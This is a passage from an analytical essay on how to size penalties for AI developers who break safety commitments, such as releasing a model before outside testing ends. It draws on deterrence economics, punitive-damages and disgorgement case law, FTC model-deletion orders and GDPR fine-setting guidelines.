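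One of his results is that a fine should cover the cost of catching the offender as well as the harm. *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) adds the probability of detection, *p*. If imposing the fine costs the state *k*, the best fine is *H*/*p* + *k*. If pursuing the large developer costs a regulator €5 million, the penalty rises from €160 million to €165 million. The developer's own legal bills need no adjustment because it already pays them.

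Polinsky and Shavell (1998) also applied the principle to punitive damages, which American juries can award on top of compensation. In *Punitive Damages*, they argue that courts should ordinarily award these damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. The one other reason they mention is to take away gains from malicious acts that society does not value. Otherwise, they criticize the weight that American law puts on a defendant's wealth and on how badly it behaved.

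For AI commitments, this view would lead to larger penalties for breaches that are easy to hide than for breaches that victims notice. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its servers and told OpenAI, so the penalty for that kind of harm might need little or no multiplier. A developer that promises not to train on a customer's documents and then does so may never be found out, which would justify a large multiplier. The developer's €20 billion turnover would not affect the penalty in either case.

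American courts do not follow this approach. They generally require bad conduct before awarding punitive damages, and the Supreme Court has presumptively limited them to about ten times the actual harm. Calandrillo (2010), in *Penalizing Punitive Damages*, argues that courts should award punitive damages against a defendant that was likely to escape liability, even if its conduct was not egregious, and that the ten-times limit has no economic basis. With €40 million of harm, the limit would be €400 million, and *H*/*p* would exceed it if the chance of detection were below 10%.

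Craswell (1999) argues in *Deterrence and Damages* that a court should estimate *p* from what the defendant knew when it acted. Otherwise, every defendant could claim that its chance of being caught was 100%, since it has been caught, and that no multiplier should apply. If an engineer happened to keep an email that proved the early release was deliberate, the court should ignore that luck when it sets the multiplier.

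The large developer would still have reason to dispute the estimate of *p*. If the court puts *p* at 20%, the developer owes €200 million, but if its lawyers persuade the court to raise *p* to 25%, it owes €160 million. That saves it €40 million, as much as it would save by winning the whole case under a compensation-only rule.

### Heavy fines and few investigators

The formula *H*/*p* takes the detection probability *p* as given, but governments can change *p* by spending more or less on detection. Becker pointed out that they can save money by spending less and fining more. An expected penalty of €40 million can come from a 25% chance of paying €160 million, a 10% chance of paying €400 million or a 1% chance of paying €4 billion. The last option needs the fewest investigators. If companies care only about the average outcome, the cheapest policy is to make detection very rare and fines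 enormous. Becker thought this helped explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished the few criminals they caught so harshly.

He did not think that governments should always do this. He quoted Bentham's rule that "the more deficient in certainty a punishment is, the severer it should be", and replied that it holds if the probability of punishment is fixed. When the state chooses both probability and severity, he argued, it should often raise them together for the most harmful offences. American figures for 1960 fit this pattern. Courts convicted someone for about 58% of known murders and 11% of known larcenies, and state prisoners served about ten years for murder and under two for larceny. A regulator following this logic would use both more investigators and larger fines to enforce the promises that matter most.

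Later work has found several more problems with relying on rare, heavy fines. The simplest is that a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose the small developer could raise at most €30 million. With a 25% detection probability, its expected penalty is €7.5 million, which is more than its €5 million gain, so it keeps its promise. If the regulator cuts the probability to 10% and raises the fine from €160 million to €400 million, the developer can still pay only €30 million, so its expected penalty falls to €3 million and it releases early. Craswell adds that very large penalties could encourage companies to operate with less capital, which would make the problem worse.

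Some people dislike risk and will pay to avoid a small chance of a ruinous fine, even if the average cost is modest. Polinsky and Shavell showed in 1979 that the best fine is then usually below the maximum, because bearing the risk itself makes people worse off. This applies more to a founder whose wealth is all in one start-up than to a large listed company, whose shareholders can spread their risks. Courts also make mistakes, so companies that kept their promises would bear some of the risk too.

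Another problem is that a developer facing the maximum fine for any breach has no reason to stop at a small one. If it pays €4 billion for releasing a model a day early, it may as well release it 90 days early and skip the other tests. Penalties must rise with the harm to discourage these larger breaches, an effect economists call marginal deterrence. Becker's cheaper alternative loses this effect, but Polinsky and Shavell note that the multiplier principle preserves it automatically, because the expected penalty equals the harm at every level.

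Inspectors also tend to find several kinds of breach at once. An official who reads a developer's release records might find a skipped test, a late incident report and a misleading public statement. A government that halved the number of inspections could double the fine for late reports to compensate, but if the fine for the worst breaches were already at the legal maximum, it would deter those breaches less.

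Courts may also be unwilling to impose enormous fines. Becker noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment looks too severe, and Craswell added that prosecutors may be reluctant to bring cases for the same reason.

Polinsky and Shavell find that even a well-designed system should usually keep the expected fine somewhat below the harm, because the last bit of deterrence costs more to enforce than it is worth. When a government has to pay for detection, *H*/*p* is therefore closer to an upper limit than a target.

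### Craswell's objection

The case for multiplying penalties assumes that a company's chance of punishment doesn't depend on how well it behaves. Craswell argues that this is usually false, and that when it is, a multiplier can easily deter too much.

His example is a firm whose operations carry a 1% risk of leaking toxic waste. A leak would do $6 million of damage, so the expected harm is $60,000. The firm can change its operations so that a leak would do only $5 million of damage. The risk stays at 1%, so the expected harm falls to $50,000. The change is worth making if it costs less than $10,000.

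If the firm always pays for its leaks, changing its operations saves it $10,000 in expected liability, which is the right incentive. If it has only a 25% chance of being held liable, the same change lowers its expected liability from $15,000 to $12,500. It saves only $2,500 and will reject many changes worth making. Multiplying damages by four restores the saving to $10,000, which is the standard argument for the multiplier.

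Suppose instead that the firm has a 25% chance of being held liable if it changes nothing, but only a 10% chance if it makes the change, perhaps because prosecutors go easier on firms that are visibly trying. With no multiplier, its expected liability is $15,000 without the change and $5,000 with it. The change saves it exactly $10,000, so plain compensation already gives the right incentive. The firm still escapes liability most of the time, which weakens its incentive to change, but in this example the lower chance of liability after the change exactly offsets that.

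If a court multiplies damages by four, the firm's expected liability is $60,000 without the change and $20,000 with it, so the firm would spend up to $40,000 on a change worth $10,000. The traditional formula would set the multiplier at four for a careless firm and higher for a careful one, yet a multiplier of four already produces far too much deterrence. The firm's incentive depends on how much it saves by behaving better, and a multiplier increases that saving.

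Craswell compares three ways for the law to deal with this. A court can work out a multiplier for each defendant from that defendant's own probability, or the law can use one multiplier for everybody, or one fine for everybody. Say that a careless firm causes harm *H*₁ and has probability *p*₁ of paying, while a careful firm causes *H*₂ and has probability *p*₂. For a choice between two levels of care, his method gives:

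- case-by-case multiplier: 1/*p*₁ for the careless firm and 1/*p*₂ for the careful one
- single multiplier: (*H*₁ − *H*₂) / (*p*₁*H*₁ − *p*₂*H*₂)
- single fine: (*H*₁ − *H*₂) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)

The table applies these to the leak. Craswell works through most of the cases where the careful firm's probability is 20%, 10% or 5%, and the other figures use the same arithmetic.

| Careful firm's chance of being held liable (careless firm: 25%) | Case-by-case penalty, careless / careful | Best single multiplier | Best single fine |
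|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $24 million / $20 million | 4 | No fine works |
| 24% | $24 million / $20.8 million | 3.3 | $100 million |
| 20% | $24 million / $25 million | 2 | $20 million |
| 10% | $24 million / $50 million | 1 | $6.7 million |
| 5% | $24 million / $100 million | 0.8 | $5 million |

The best single multiplier falls quickly as the careful firm's chances improve. In the last row it is below one, so firms should pay less than the harm they cause. A single fine can be well above or well below the case-by-case penalty. A single fine gives firms only one reason to improve, the lower chance of paying, so it has to be very large if improving barely changes that chance.

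Case-by-case multipliers give the right incentive in every row, because the careful firm's larger multiplier cancels out its extra reward. They also need only two facts, the harm and the probability. But they look unfair. In the 10% row, a firm held liable pays $50 million if it took the extra precaution and $24 million if it did not. Craswell doubts that the public would understand why. Case-by-case multipliers also give both sides a reason to spend heavily on arguing about probabilities.

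A legislature can set a single multiplier or fine using better statistics than a jury would have. The penalties are usually smaller, which helps when firms have limited assets. But the legislature has to know how much a firm's chance of punishment would have changed if it had behaved slightly better, which is much harder to estimate than the chance itself. Craswell notes that real legal systems almost never use case-by-case multipliers. American antitrust law, for example, triples damages for everyone. California's $1 million maximum per violation works more like a single fine, although courts can go lower for less severe breaches.

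A single multiplier also works poorly for breaches of different sizes. Suppose that releasing the model 45 days early does €20 million of harm and carries a 15% chance of a penalty, while releasing it 90 days early does €40 million of harm and carries a 25% chance. Dividing each harm by its chance of a penalty gives penalties of €133 million and €160 million. For a developer choosing between 45 and 90 days, the best single multiplier is about 2.9, which gives €57 million and €114 million. The second 45 days then add €20 million to the expected penalty, equal to the harm they add. But the expected penalty for the first 45 days is only about €9 million, less than half the harm, so a developer deciding whether to release early at all would be undercharged.

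### How far the objection reaches

Craswell's argument depends on how the chance of punishment responds to a company's behaviour. A company pays only if someone detects the breach, someone brings a case, and a court finds the company liable and sets an amount. Detection often has little to do with how bad the breach is. A speeding driver gets caught if a police officer happens to be there, whether the car is slightly or far over the limit. But officials with small budgets pick the worst cases to prosecute. Courts are also more likely to hold a company liable if it fell far short of the standard, and to give a well-behaved company the benefit of the doubt about damages.

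The same would probably be true of AI commitments. An attorney general with time for one case would rather sue a developer that skipped outside testing altogether than one that stopped after ten of the promised twelve weeks.

The objection no longer applies if careful companies pay nothing and careless ones pay only for the extra harm they caused. In the leak example, a careless firm would owe the extra $1 million of damage. A multiplier of four then gives an expected saving of exactly $10,000, however the careful firm's chance of punishment changes. Craswell thinks courts seldom separate the extra harm this precisely.

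In the early-release example, the €40 million is the harm from the breach. Suppose the model would have caused €60 million of losses even after full testing, and €100 million without it. A court should multiply only the €40 million difference. If it multiplied the whole €100 million by four, the penalty would be €400 million and the expected penalty €100 million, two and a half times the harm caused by the breach. Showing which losses the missing test would have prevented may be the hardest part of applying the multiplier principle to AI.

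### When customers have to sue

If victims must sue for themselves, the chance of detection depends partly on the penalty. Hylton and Miceli (2002) assume in *Should Tort Damages Be Multiplied?* that every victim knows who caused the harm, but that some don't sue because it costs too much. If one victim in ten sues, the traditional formula gives a multiplier of ten. But all the victims may sue if awards are ten times as large, and the injurer would then pay ten times the harm.

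Suppose the large developer's early release costs 200 business customers €200,000 each, for the same €40 million in total. Fifty have their own lawyers and can sue cheaply, but a lawsuit would cost each of the others €300,000. If courts award only compensation, just the fifty sue and the developer pays €10 million. If courts award four times the loss, each customer can collect €800,000, so all 200 sue and the developer pays €160 million, four times the harm. A regulator's fine avoids this problem because the regulator brings only one case.

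Lawsuits also cost money. In one of Hylton and Miceli's examples, an injurer can spend $20 on care to cut the chance of a $100 injury from 75% to 25%, and each side spends $61 on any lawsuit. If nobody can sue, the injurer takes no care and the expected cost to society is $75. If victims can sue, the injurer takes care, but the expected cost to society is slightly higher at $75.50, which is the $20 spent on care plus a 25% chance of losing $222 to the injury and both sides' legal costs.

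They therefore distinguish two multipliers. One makes injurers face the full social cost of their conduct, including victims' legal costs, and is always above one. The other minimises the total cost of injuries, precautions and lawsuits. It is always lower than the first and can even be below one, so that some victims get nothing. The choice between them depends partly on whether courts exist to correct wrongs or to reduce costs.

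Hylton and Miceli use American data from the 1980s to estimate that the higher of the two multipliers is about two for accident cases overall. They call the estimate preliminary, and breaches of AI contracts may be quite different from car accidents. But the estimate is a reason to doubt that a 25% chance of a successful claim justifies quadruple damages when the chance is low because customers find it too expensive to sue.

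Customers also pay for the penalties that protect them. Craswell describes a multiplier as adding a lottery ticket to the product. In the early-release example, if the developer passes on its expected liability, customers pay €10 million more in total under plain compensation, or €40 million more under quadruple damages, which pay them €160 million one time in four. Customers who dislike risk would prefer the lower price, and no insurer is likely to buy the ticket from them.

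Craswell (1996), in *Damage Multipliers in Market Relationships*, finds that this could in principle raise or lower the best multiplier, but his simulations suggest reductions of roughly 4% to 40%. In the example, that would reduce €160 million to roughly €96 million to €154 million. The adjustment applies only to damages paid to customers. Hugging Face was not buying anything from OpenAI's test agents, so a penalty for harming a company in its position needs no such reduction.

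### Which AI commitments fit

The multiplier principle works best when even a careful company can cause harm by chance and is liable whenever it does. Economists call this strict liability. A developer might promise a hospital that patient records will never leak from its system, and agree to pay for any leak. Better security would make leaks rarer but not impossible. If half of all leaks come to light for reasons unrelated to the developer's security, doubling the damages gives it the right incentive to spend more on security. It also gives the developer a reason to consider whether to handle patient records at all. Polinsky and Shavell point out that companies that pay only when they fall below a standard have too little reason to limit how much of a risky activity they do.

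A deployer's promise to refund customers for losses from a chatbot's wrong answers would fit for the same reason, as would a promise about how often a service will be available.

Dividing harm by the chance of detection fits vaguer promises badly. Safety frameworks often refer to "appropriate" safeguards or "adequate" monitoring, and a developer can fall a little or a long way short. The further short it falls, the more likely a regulator is to sue and a court is to find a breach. Craswell describes this situation, in which a constant multiplier of 1/*p* deters too much. Developers might pay for monitoring that does little good just to be clearly in compliance.

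A promise to wait until outside testers finish is different because the developer either waits or does not. If courts never penalise a developer that waited, a company that keeps the promise causes no harm and has no chance of being penalised, so all three of Craswell's formulas give €160 million. The formulas disagree if courts sometimes make mistakes. If a developer that waited still had a 5% chance of a wrongful penalty, the best single fine would be €40 million divided by 20%, or €200 million.

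But for a clear promise like this, getting the penalty exactly right matters much less. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a $1,000 harm that has a 25% chance of being detected and that someone can prevent by spending $700. The formula gives a fine of $4,000, but any fine above $2,800 would work, and a much larger one would do no damage because people can avoid it by taking the precaution. Robert Cooter, a legal scholar, calls this kind of payment a sanction rather than a price.

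The argument for a very large penalty assumes that the promise is worth keeping. If the last month of testing only repeats earlier work, a very large penalty makes the developer wait for nothing, while a €160 million penalty still lets it release the model when the gain is greater than the harm. The choice depends on how much regulators and customers trust the promise. If they want the developer to keep it every time, the penalty has to depend on the developer's gain from breaking it, which *H*/*p* leaves out.

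## The case for making the breach unprofitable

A developer that faces a penalty of *H*/*p* can choose to break a promise and pay the penalty, as the large developer does in the early-release example. Cooter's *Prices and Sanctions* (1984) distinguishes such payments from penalties meant to stop the conduct altogether. It defines a price as money paid for doing something the law permits, and a sanction as a penalty for doing something the law forbids.

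Prices and sanctions affect behaviour differently, according to a 1985 summary of Cooter's article in the Cato Institute's *Planning Their Way to Poverty*. A price rises gradually, so a developer would owe a little more for each extra day of early release. A sanction applies in full once someone crosses the line between permitted and forbidden conduct, so releasing a model one day early would bring the whole penalty. Most sanctions are larger than needed to deter most people, so moderate changes in their size or in how often officials enforce them have little effect. People respond much more to where the line is. If a developer promises outside testing before "general release", it has a reason to call its launch a preview, and a bigger fine won't help much if a court accepts the label.

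Cooter's choice between a sanction and a price depends on which facts officials can find more easily. They should use a sanction if they know what behaviour they want but cannot measure the harm in each case, and a price if they can measure the harm but don't know how much of the activity is best. A sanction suits a promise of outside testing, because the developer has written down what it will do, while the harm to strangers from an untested model is very hard to measure. A price suits a promise about service availability, because a customer can estimate what an hour of downtime costs and nobody knows the ideal amount of downtime.

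De Geest (2014), in *Irredeemable Acts, Rent Seeking, and the Limits of the Legal System*, distinguishes sanctions, which suit acts whose right amount is always zero, such as violence, from prices, which suit all other acts. He complains that Cooter never explained why the right amount is zero for some acts and not for others. The question is hard for AI commitments, because an urgent security fix can make an early release worthwhile.

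### The smallest penalty that works

To make the breach unprofitable, the expected penalty has to exceed the gain:

*pF* > *G*, so *F* > *G*/*p*.

For the large developer, this means a penalty of more than €720 million (€180 million divided by 25%). For the small developer, it means more than €20 million.

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from early release | €180 million | €5 million |
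| Average profit if the penalty is €160 million (*H*/*p*) | €140 million | a loss of €35 million |
| Average profit if the penalty equals the gain | €135 million | €3.75 million |
| Penalty needed to make the breach unprofitable | more than €720 million | more than €20 million |

A penalty equal to the company's gain doesn't deter a breach unless detection is certain. The large developer would keep its €180 million gain three times out of four.

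For the small developer, the minimum sanction is only half the measurable harm of €40 million, so compensation alone would make it wait. A penalty sized by the gain should therefore add to compensation, not replace it. The large developer might pay €40 million to the bank and a little over €680 million to the state.

In *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis*, Cooter (1999) calls the sum that leaves a wrongdoer no better or worse off "perfect disgorgement". He argues that for forbidden acts, courts should start from the wrongdoer's gain rather than the victim's loss, and should usually impose the smallest punishment that deters. He admits that this works perfectly only if courts make no mistakes and wrongdoers are rational, informed and able to pay.

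The minimum penalty for the large developer is 3.6% of its turnover, which is more than the AI Act allows for breaches by providers of general-purpose models. At the Act's ceiling of €600 million, an early release would be unprofitable only if the detection probability were above 30%.

Nobody knows these figures exactly, so a legislature would want a margin for error. That margin would do little harm if a company that keeps its promise can never be liable. If the gain might be as high as €300 million, the legislature could set the penalty above €1.2 billion, and a developer that waits for its testers would still pay nothing.

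The penalty must be larger if courts make mistakes. Suppose a developer that waited still had a 5% chance of a wrongful penalty. Breaking the promise then raises its chance of paying by only 20 percentage points, so the penalty has to exceed €180 million divided by 20%, or €900 million. A developer that did nothing wrong would face an expected cost of €45 million for having made the promise. Craswell's solution is to reserve very large penalties for conduct that no court would confuse with reasonable behaviour, such as reckless disregard for safety. For AI testing, a clear trigger could also prevent wrongful penalties, because a court can easily check whether a model went on sale before the date on the testers' signed report.

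The penalty should also apply only to deliberate breaches. Cooter points out that every driver occasionally misses a stop sign, and that compensation already gives drivers the right reason to pay attention. A penalty beyond that encourages "unreasonably costly vigilance". The same reasoning applies to a developer whose misuse monitoring fails for two hours because of a software bug. An early release is different because somebody has to decide on it.

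### Courts that take the profit

In the United States, the main basis for taking profits from a broken contract is section 39 of the *Restatement (Third) of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment*, a summary of the law that courts can choose to follow. Open Casebook's *Restatement (3d) Restitution 36, 38 and 39* reproduces the text, which lets a customer claim the profit from a breach if the breach was deliberate and damages do not protect the customer adequately. Damages are usually inadequate if the customer cannot use them to buy a full equivalent of what the other side promised. Profit includes money saved as well as money earned, so the developer's savings on testers' fees would count.

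The bank in the early-release example could claim either its loss of €40 million or the developer's profit of up to €180 million, but not both. The developer would argue that the bank could have used damages to buy a fully tested model from a rival. The bank would answer that no purchase can undo 90 days of running its business on an untested one, which seems the better argument if the model handled sensitive decisions. A harder problem is that the developer may have made the same promise to 200 customers, and Section 39 has no rule for dividing one profit among them.

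English courts are more reluctant to take away the profits of a breach. The leading case is the House of Lords' *Attorney General v. Blake* (2000). George Blake, a British intelligence officer who spied for the Soviet Union, had promised never to disclose official information. He escaped from prison in 1966 and later published his autobiography. By then the information was no longer secret, and the book caused no measurable loss. The court still awarded the government the roughly £90,000 that the publisher owed him.

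Lord Nicholls, who gave the main judgment, said that courts should take profits only in exceptional cases. He suggested asking whether the victim had a legitimate interest in preventing the profit-making activity. He agreed that it is not enough by itself that the breach was cynical and deliberate, or that it let the defendant make a more profitable contract elsewhere. An early release to beat a rival might have only these features.

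He also approved a milder remedy from the 1974 case *Wrotham Park*, in which a property developer had built homes in breach of a restriction on the land. The judge refused to order their demolition and instead awarded 5% of the expected profit, as the sum the claimant could reasonably have charged for lifting the restriction. Here, 5% of €180 million would be €9 million, less than a quarter of the bank's loss.

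The UK Supreme Court has since limited even that remedy in *Morris-Garner and another v One Step (Support) Ltd* (2018). A woman sold her share of a business supporting young people leaving care for £3.15 million and agreed not to compete for three years. She and another defendant then competed through a company they had secretly set up, and later sold their shares in it for £12.8 million. The lower courts allowed damages equal to the price of a hypothetical release from the promise. The Supreme Court sent the case back for a judge to measure the actual financial loss. A hypothetical fee is the right measure only if the breach takes away something like an asset, as when a defendant breaks a land restriction or an intellectual property agreement.

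The bank's loss from an early release is mostly ordinary financial loss, so an English court would probably award €40 million. If a developer breaches a contract by training on a customer's documents, the customer has a better claim to a fee, because the developer took something it would normally have to pay for. A public body might recover more. Lord Sumption, in a separate judgment, described the government's interest in *Blake* as going beyond financial compensation, and a state that has obtained a safety undertaking could argue that its interest does too.

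None of these remedies is adjusted for the probability of detection. Even when a court takes the whole profit from the breach in front of it, the developer keeps the profits from undetected breaches, which leaves the large developer with its average of €135 million. The claim for OpenAI's profits in California has the same limit, although California is also asking for civil penalties.

### Orders to delete models

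The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has sometimes made companies delete models they built with wrongly obtained data. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces it to the 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, which had collected data from Facebook users. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Algorithm disgorgement* describes later orders, and *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) covers the recent ones.

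| Company | What the order or settlement required | Described by |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Delete algorithms or equations that came even partly from the illegally collected data | Mintz |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Delete models and algorithms developed even partly with illegally collected user data, within 90 days | Mintz |
| An education technology company, 2023 | Delete models and algorithms developed with students' data | Business & Human Rights Resource Centre |
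| Amazon (Ring cameras), 2023 | Delete data products, including algorithms, from videos it unlawfully reviewed | Business & Human Rights Resource Centre |
| Amazon (children's data), 2023 | Delete children's data, location data and other voice recordings | Business & Human Rights Resource Centre |
| Disney, 2025 | Pay $10 million; no deletion | Hughes and Whitford |
| OkCupid and Match, 2026 | Stop misrepresenting how they use data; no payment and no deletion | Hughes and Whitford |

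The FTC seems to be moving away from deletion orders. In March 2026, on the day the FTC released the OkCupid settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador said that such orders "are viewed as the more extreme measures", though he added that all options were still on the table. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes a January 2025 executive order that told agencies to review actions taken under the previous administration's AI order. The 2025 order can't be the whole explanation, because the FTC was ordering deletion years before the earlier order existed. Two settlements don't prove that the FTC has given up on deleting models, but a company that misused data in 2026 had less reason to fear deletion than one that did so in 2023.

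Deletion has a big advantage over taking profits because nobody has to calculate the profit. The lawyers Gesser, Rubin and Gressel call it a powerful deterrent because complex models can take years and millions of dollars to build and are hard to replace. They also note that the FTC usually settles its cases, and that a settlement can include remedies a court might not order.

But the cost of deletion has little to do with the gain from the breach. Suppose the small developer spends €30 million training a model and improperly includes one customer's documents, which add €1 million to its value. An order to delete models built "in whole or in part" with the data destroys the full €30 million investment. If the developer was about to replace the model anyway, the same order costs it almost nothing.

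Deletion is also a poor remedy for a broken promise about timing, because the large developer trained its model lawfully and merely released it too soon. An order to withdraw the model until the testers finish would fit better, and the European Commission can make one under the AI Act. Withdrawal would stop further gains but let the developer keep what it had already gained, including any customers who stayed.

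### Estimating the gain from an early release

No established method exists for estimating what a developer gains by releasing a model early, so courts would have to borrow from other fields. Roach (2008), an article on intellectual property cases, covers the questions that arise when a court measures a wrongdoer's profit. The same questions would arise here, including which profits the breach caused, whether the developer can deduct its fixed costs, and how to divide profits that have several causes.

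Suppose the large developer's €180 million has two parts. It earns €90 million by selling the new model for an extra 90 days at a profit of €1 million a day, and another €90 million from customers who would have gone to the rival but stay with the developer after the rival launches.

The extra sales are easy to overstate. If the replacement date is fixed, releasing the model early adds 90 days of sales. But if the replacement also comes 90 days sooner, the developer earns the same money earlier. For a model that sells for one year, bringing €365 million forward by 90 days at 10% interest is worth only about €9 million. The total gain would then be €99 million, and the minimum sanction would fall from €720 million to €396 million. The developer would therefore have a strong reason to argue that the replacement would also come sooner.

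Market share is even harder to value, because a court has to guess which customers would have chosen the rival and how long they will stay. The gain may also be hard to detect in a share price, even though investors should value all of it at once. If investors value the large developer at €200 billion, €180 million is 0.09% of that, far too small to distinguish from ordinary daily movements. A private company has no public share price.

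The developer's own forecast from when it decided to launch is probably the best evidence of its gain from the breach. It also shows the gain the company expected, which is what the decision depended on. But if regulators rely on forecasts, companies may stop writing them down.

The main objection in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1994) is that estimation errors matter more for a gain-based penalty than for a harm-based one. If the harm is much larger than the gain, slightly underestimating the gain can lead a company to cause all of that harm. For example, if a court estimates the small developer's gain at €4.5 million when it is really €5 million, the penalty is €18 million and the expected penalty is €4.5 million, so the developer releases early and causes €40 million of harm. If the court instead uses *H*/*p* and underestimates the harm by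 as much as 80%, the expected penalty is still €8 million and the developer waits.

This is a good reason not to use the gain alone. But the large developer's gain is more than four times the measurable harm, so a penalty based on that harm won't make it wait, however accurate the estimate. Dividing the larger of the harm and the gain by *p* avoids both problems. It gives a penalty of €160 million for the small developer and at least €720 million for the large one, before any margin for error.

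Much of the gain comes from a rival. That doesn't matter for deterrence, because the developer's incentive is the same wherever the money comes from, but it matters a great deal for whether the early release is worth deterring. If €60 million of the €90 million in extra sales also comes from the rival's customers, the rival loses the €150 million of business assumed earlier, and only €30 million is new value.

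William Landes's *Optimal Sanctions for Antitrust Violations* deals with a similar question, which losses to other people a penalty for price-fixing should count. Counting the rival's lost €150 million as harm raises the penalty under the multiplier principle to €760 million, the same as for the €150 million theft. That is enough to stop the large developer and is close to the gain-based penalty. Courts don't normally count sales lost to a competitor as harm, since companies lose sales to each other every day. The argument for counting them here is that the developer won them by breaking a safety promise. If the rival then skips its own tests to catch up, the lead disappears and both companies' customers are using untested models.

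### When the early release is good for users

A penalty above *G*/*p* blocks an early release, even one that would do more good than harm. In the example, blocking the release is narrowly right, because the new value is €10 million less than the bank's loss. If more than 22% of the €180 million were new value, the release would create more value than the bank loses. Users may also benefit by more than they pay, and the developer's profit doesn't include that extra benefit. An extra €25 million of benefit to users would be enough to make the release do more good than harm, provided nobody outside the contract was harmed.

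Economists have used the efficient breach argument to oppose taking profits from broken contracts. In *A Relational Critique of the Third Restatement of Restitution § 39*, Campbell disputes the assumption that a breach of contract is a "wrong". If a breach is only a choice between performing and paying, a profitable breach needs no punishment.

The usual reply is that the developer can openly ask to change its commitment, as it could under the bank's penalty clause. Cooter uses his golf clubs as an example. The law could let people take them and pay what a court thinks they are worth, but it makes people buy them from him because a sale establishes their value more cheaply than a trial. Calabresi and Melamed (1972) generalized this distinction in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*. A property rule lets the holder of a right refuse to sell it, and a liability rule lets others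 take it at a price that a court sets.

With a sanction in place, the developer would have to ask the bank before launching, when the bank could still refuse or ask for better safeguards. Without one, it has little reason to ask. In *Bredero*, a case that Lord Nicholls criticised in *Blake*, an English council sold land on terms meant to make the buyer seek permission and pay if it wanted to build more houses. The buyer built them without asking, and the council received £2 in damages.

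The bank can agree to an early release for itself, but not for the people a criminal might defraud with the model, so for them the request has to go to a regulator. A published framework has no counterparty, and a developer that can rewrite it the day before a launch has not really promised anything.

The other difficulty is time. The right to ask to skip the last 90 days of testing is useless if the regulator takes 90 days to consider the request. A developer could write exceptions for the obvious cases into the promise, such as letting an urgent security fix go out early if the outside testers agree that the remaining tests aren't relevant to it. For the rest, the regulator would need to answer within a week or two, with staff who understood the tests well enough to do so.

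## The case for scaling fines to turnover, as under the GDPR

A company's gain from a breach is hard to estimate, but its turnover is reported in its accounts. European regulators have used turnover to set fines under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. The AI Act's fines have the same form, so the GDPR record is a good guide to how they might work.

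### How regulators calculate a GDPR fine

Article 83 of the GDPR caps fines at a fixed sum or a percentage of turnover, whichever is higher. The cap is €10 million or 2% for breaches of mostly organisational duties, such as keeping data secure, and €20 million or 4% for breaches of more basic rules, such as the requirement to have a legal ground for using people's data. In both cases the percentage is the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million.

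The article also requires a regulator to consider factors including how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected, whether it was deliberate, what the company did to limit the damage, and whether it has broken the rules before. The regulator can also take into account any profit from the breach. The fine must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive".

National regulators impose most of these fines. To make their methods more alike, they agreed on a common one through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which they all sit. The EDPB's *Guidelines 04/2022 on the calculation of administrative fines under the GDPR* (2023) divide the work into five steps:

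1. Decide how many breaches there are. Breaches that arise from the same or linked uses of data share one maximum, which is the maximum for the gravest of them. Unconnected breaches each get their own fine.
2. Choose a starting amount. This is up to 10% of the legal maximum for a breach of low seriousness, 10% to 20% for medium and 20% to 100% for high. The regulator may then reduce it if the company is small.
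3. Raise or lower the amount for the other factors on the list.
4. Check that the result is within the legal maximum.
5. Check that it is effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and adjust it if not.

The reductions for smaller companies are very large:

| Turnover | Share of the starting amount that remains | Highest starting amount for the more basic breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Up to €2 million | 0.2% to 0.4% | €80,000 |
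| €2 million to €10 million | 0.3% to 2% | €400,000 |
| €10 million to €50 million | 1.5% to 10% | €2 million |
| €50 million to €100 million | 8% to 20% | €4 million |
| €100 million to €250 million | 15% to 50% | €10 million |
| €250 million to €500 million | 40% to 100% | €20 million |
| Above €500 million | No reduction | 4% of turnover |

In every row, the highest starting amount is 4% of the turnover at the top of the band. The law allows a fine of €20 million on a company with sales of €2 million, but the guidelines reduce the starting amount to a few percent of turnover. The EDPB says the starting amounts are not "price tags". Regulators don't have to make the reduction, and they can still go up to the legal maximum later in the calculation.

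The later adjustments mostly reward good behaviour, though sparingly. A company with a clean record gets no credit for it, because regulators expect companies to obey the law. A company that reports its own breach before the regulator hears of it may pay less, unless the law already required the report. Craswell examined a case-by-case multiplier that works the other way, making a careful company pay more when caught because it is caught less often. Under the GDPR, a careful company is probably less likely to be fined and also pays less if it is, so the reward for care may be too large.

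### The early release under the GDPR method

A regulator could apply the GDPR's method to the early-release example, although the GDPR does not regulate when companies release AI models. Suppose the 4% maximum applies and the large developer also falsely told its customers that the outside testers had finished. The regulator would probably treat the release and the false statement as linked, so a single maximum of €800 million would cover both, whereas a California prosecutor might count them as two violations.

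The breach was deliberate, lasted 90 days and caused €40 million of harm, so the regulator would probably rate it as highly serious. That gives a starting amount between €160 million and €800 million. If the regulator chose 30% of the maximum, the starting amount would be €240 million. The developer is too big for a reduction.

Next the regulator considers the developer's profit. In a hypothetical EDPB example, a credit rating agency profits from charging people to see their own data, and the regulator raises its fine from €100,000 to €130,000. The EDPB warns against treating such increases as precedents, but the same 30% increase here would bring the fine to €312 million, well within the maximum.

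The last step is to check whether the fine is dissuasive, and €312 million is not. With a 25% detection probability, the expected fine is €78 million and the gain is €180 million, so the developer would still release early. Under the guidelines, a fine's dissuasiveness depends partly on how likely it is to be imposed, and the regulator may apply a "deterrence multiplier", but there is no formula for one. The gain-based formula, *G*/*p*, requires more than €720 million. That is within the €800 million maximum, but the regulator would have to more than double its figure based on an estimated detection probability.

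For the small developer, with a turnover of €50 million, the maximum fine is €20 million, and 30% of it is €6 million. If the regulator reduces that to 10%, the most the guidelines suggest for a company of this size, the starting amount is €600,000. Adding 30% for the profit brings it to €780,000.

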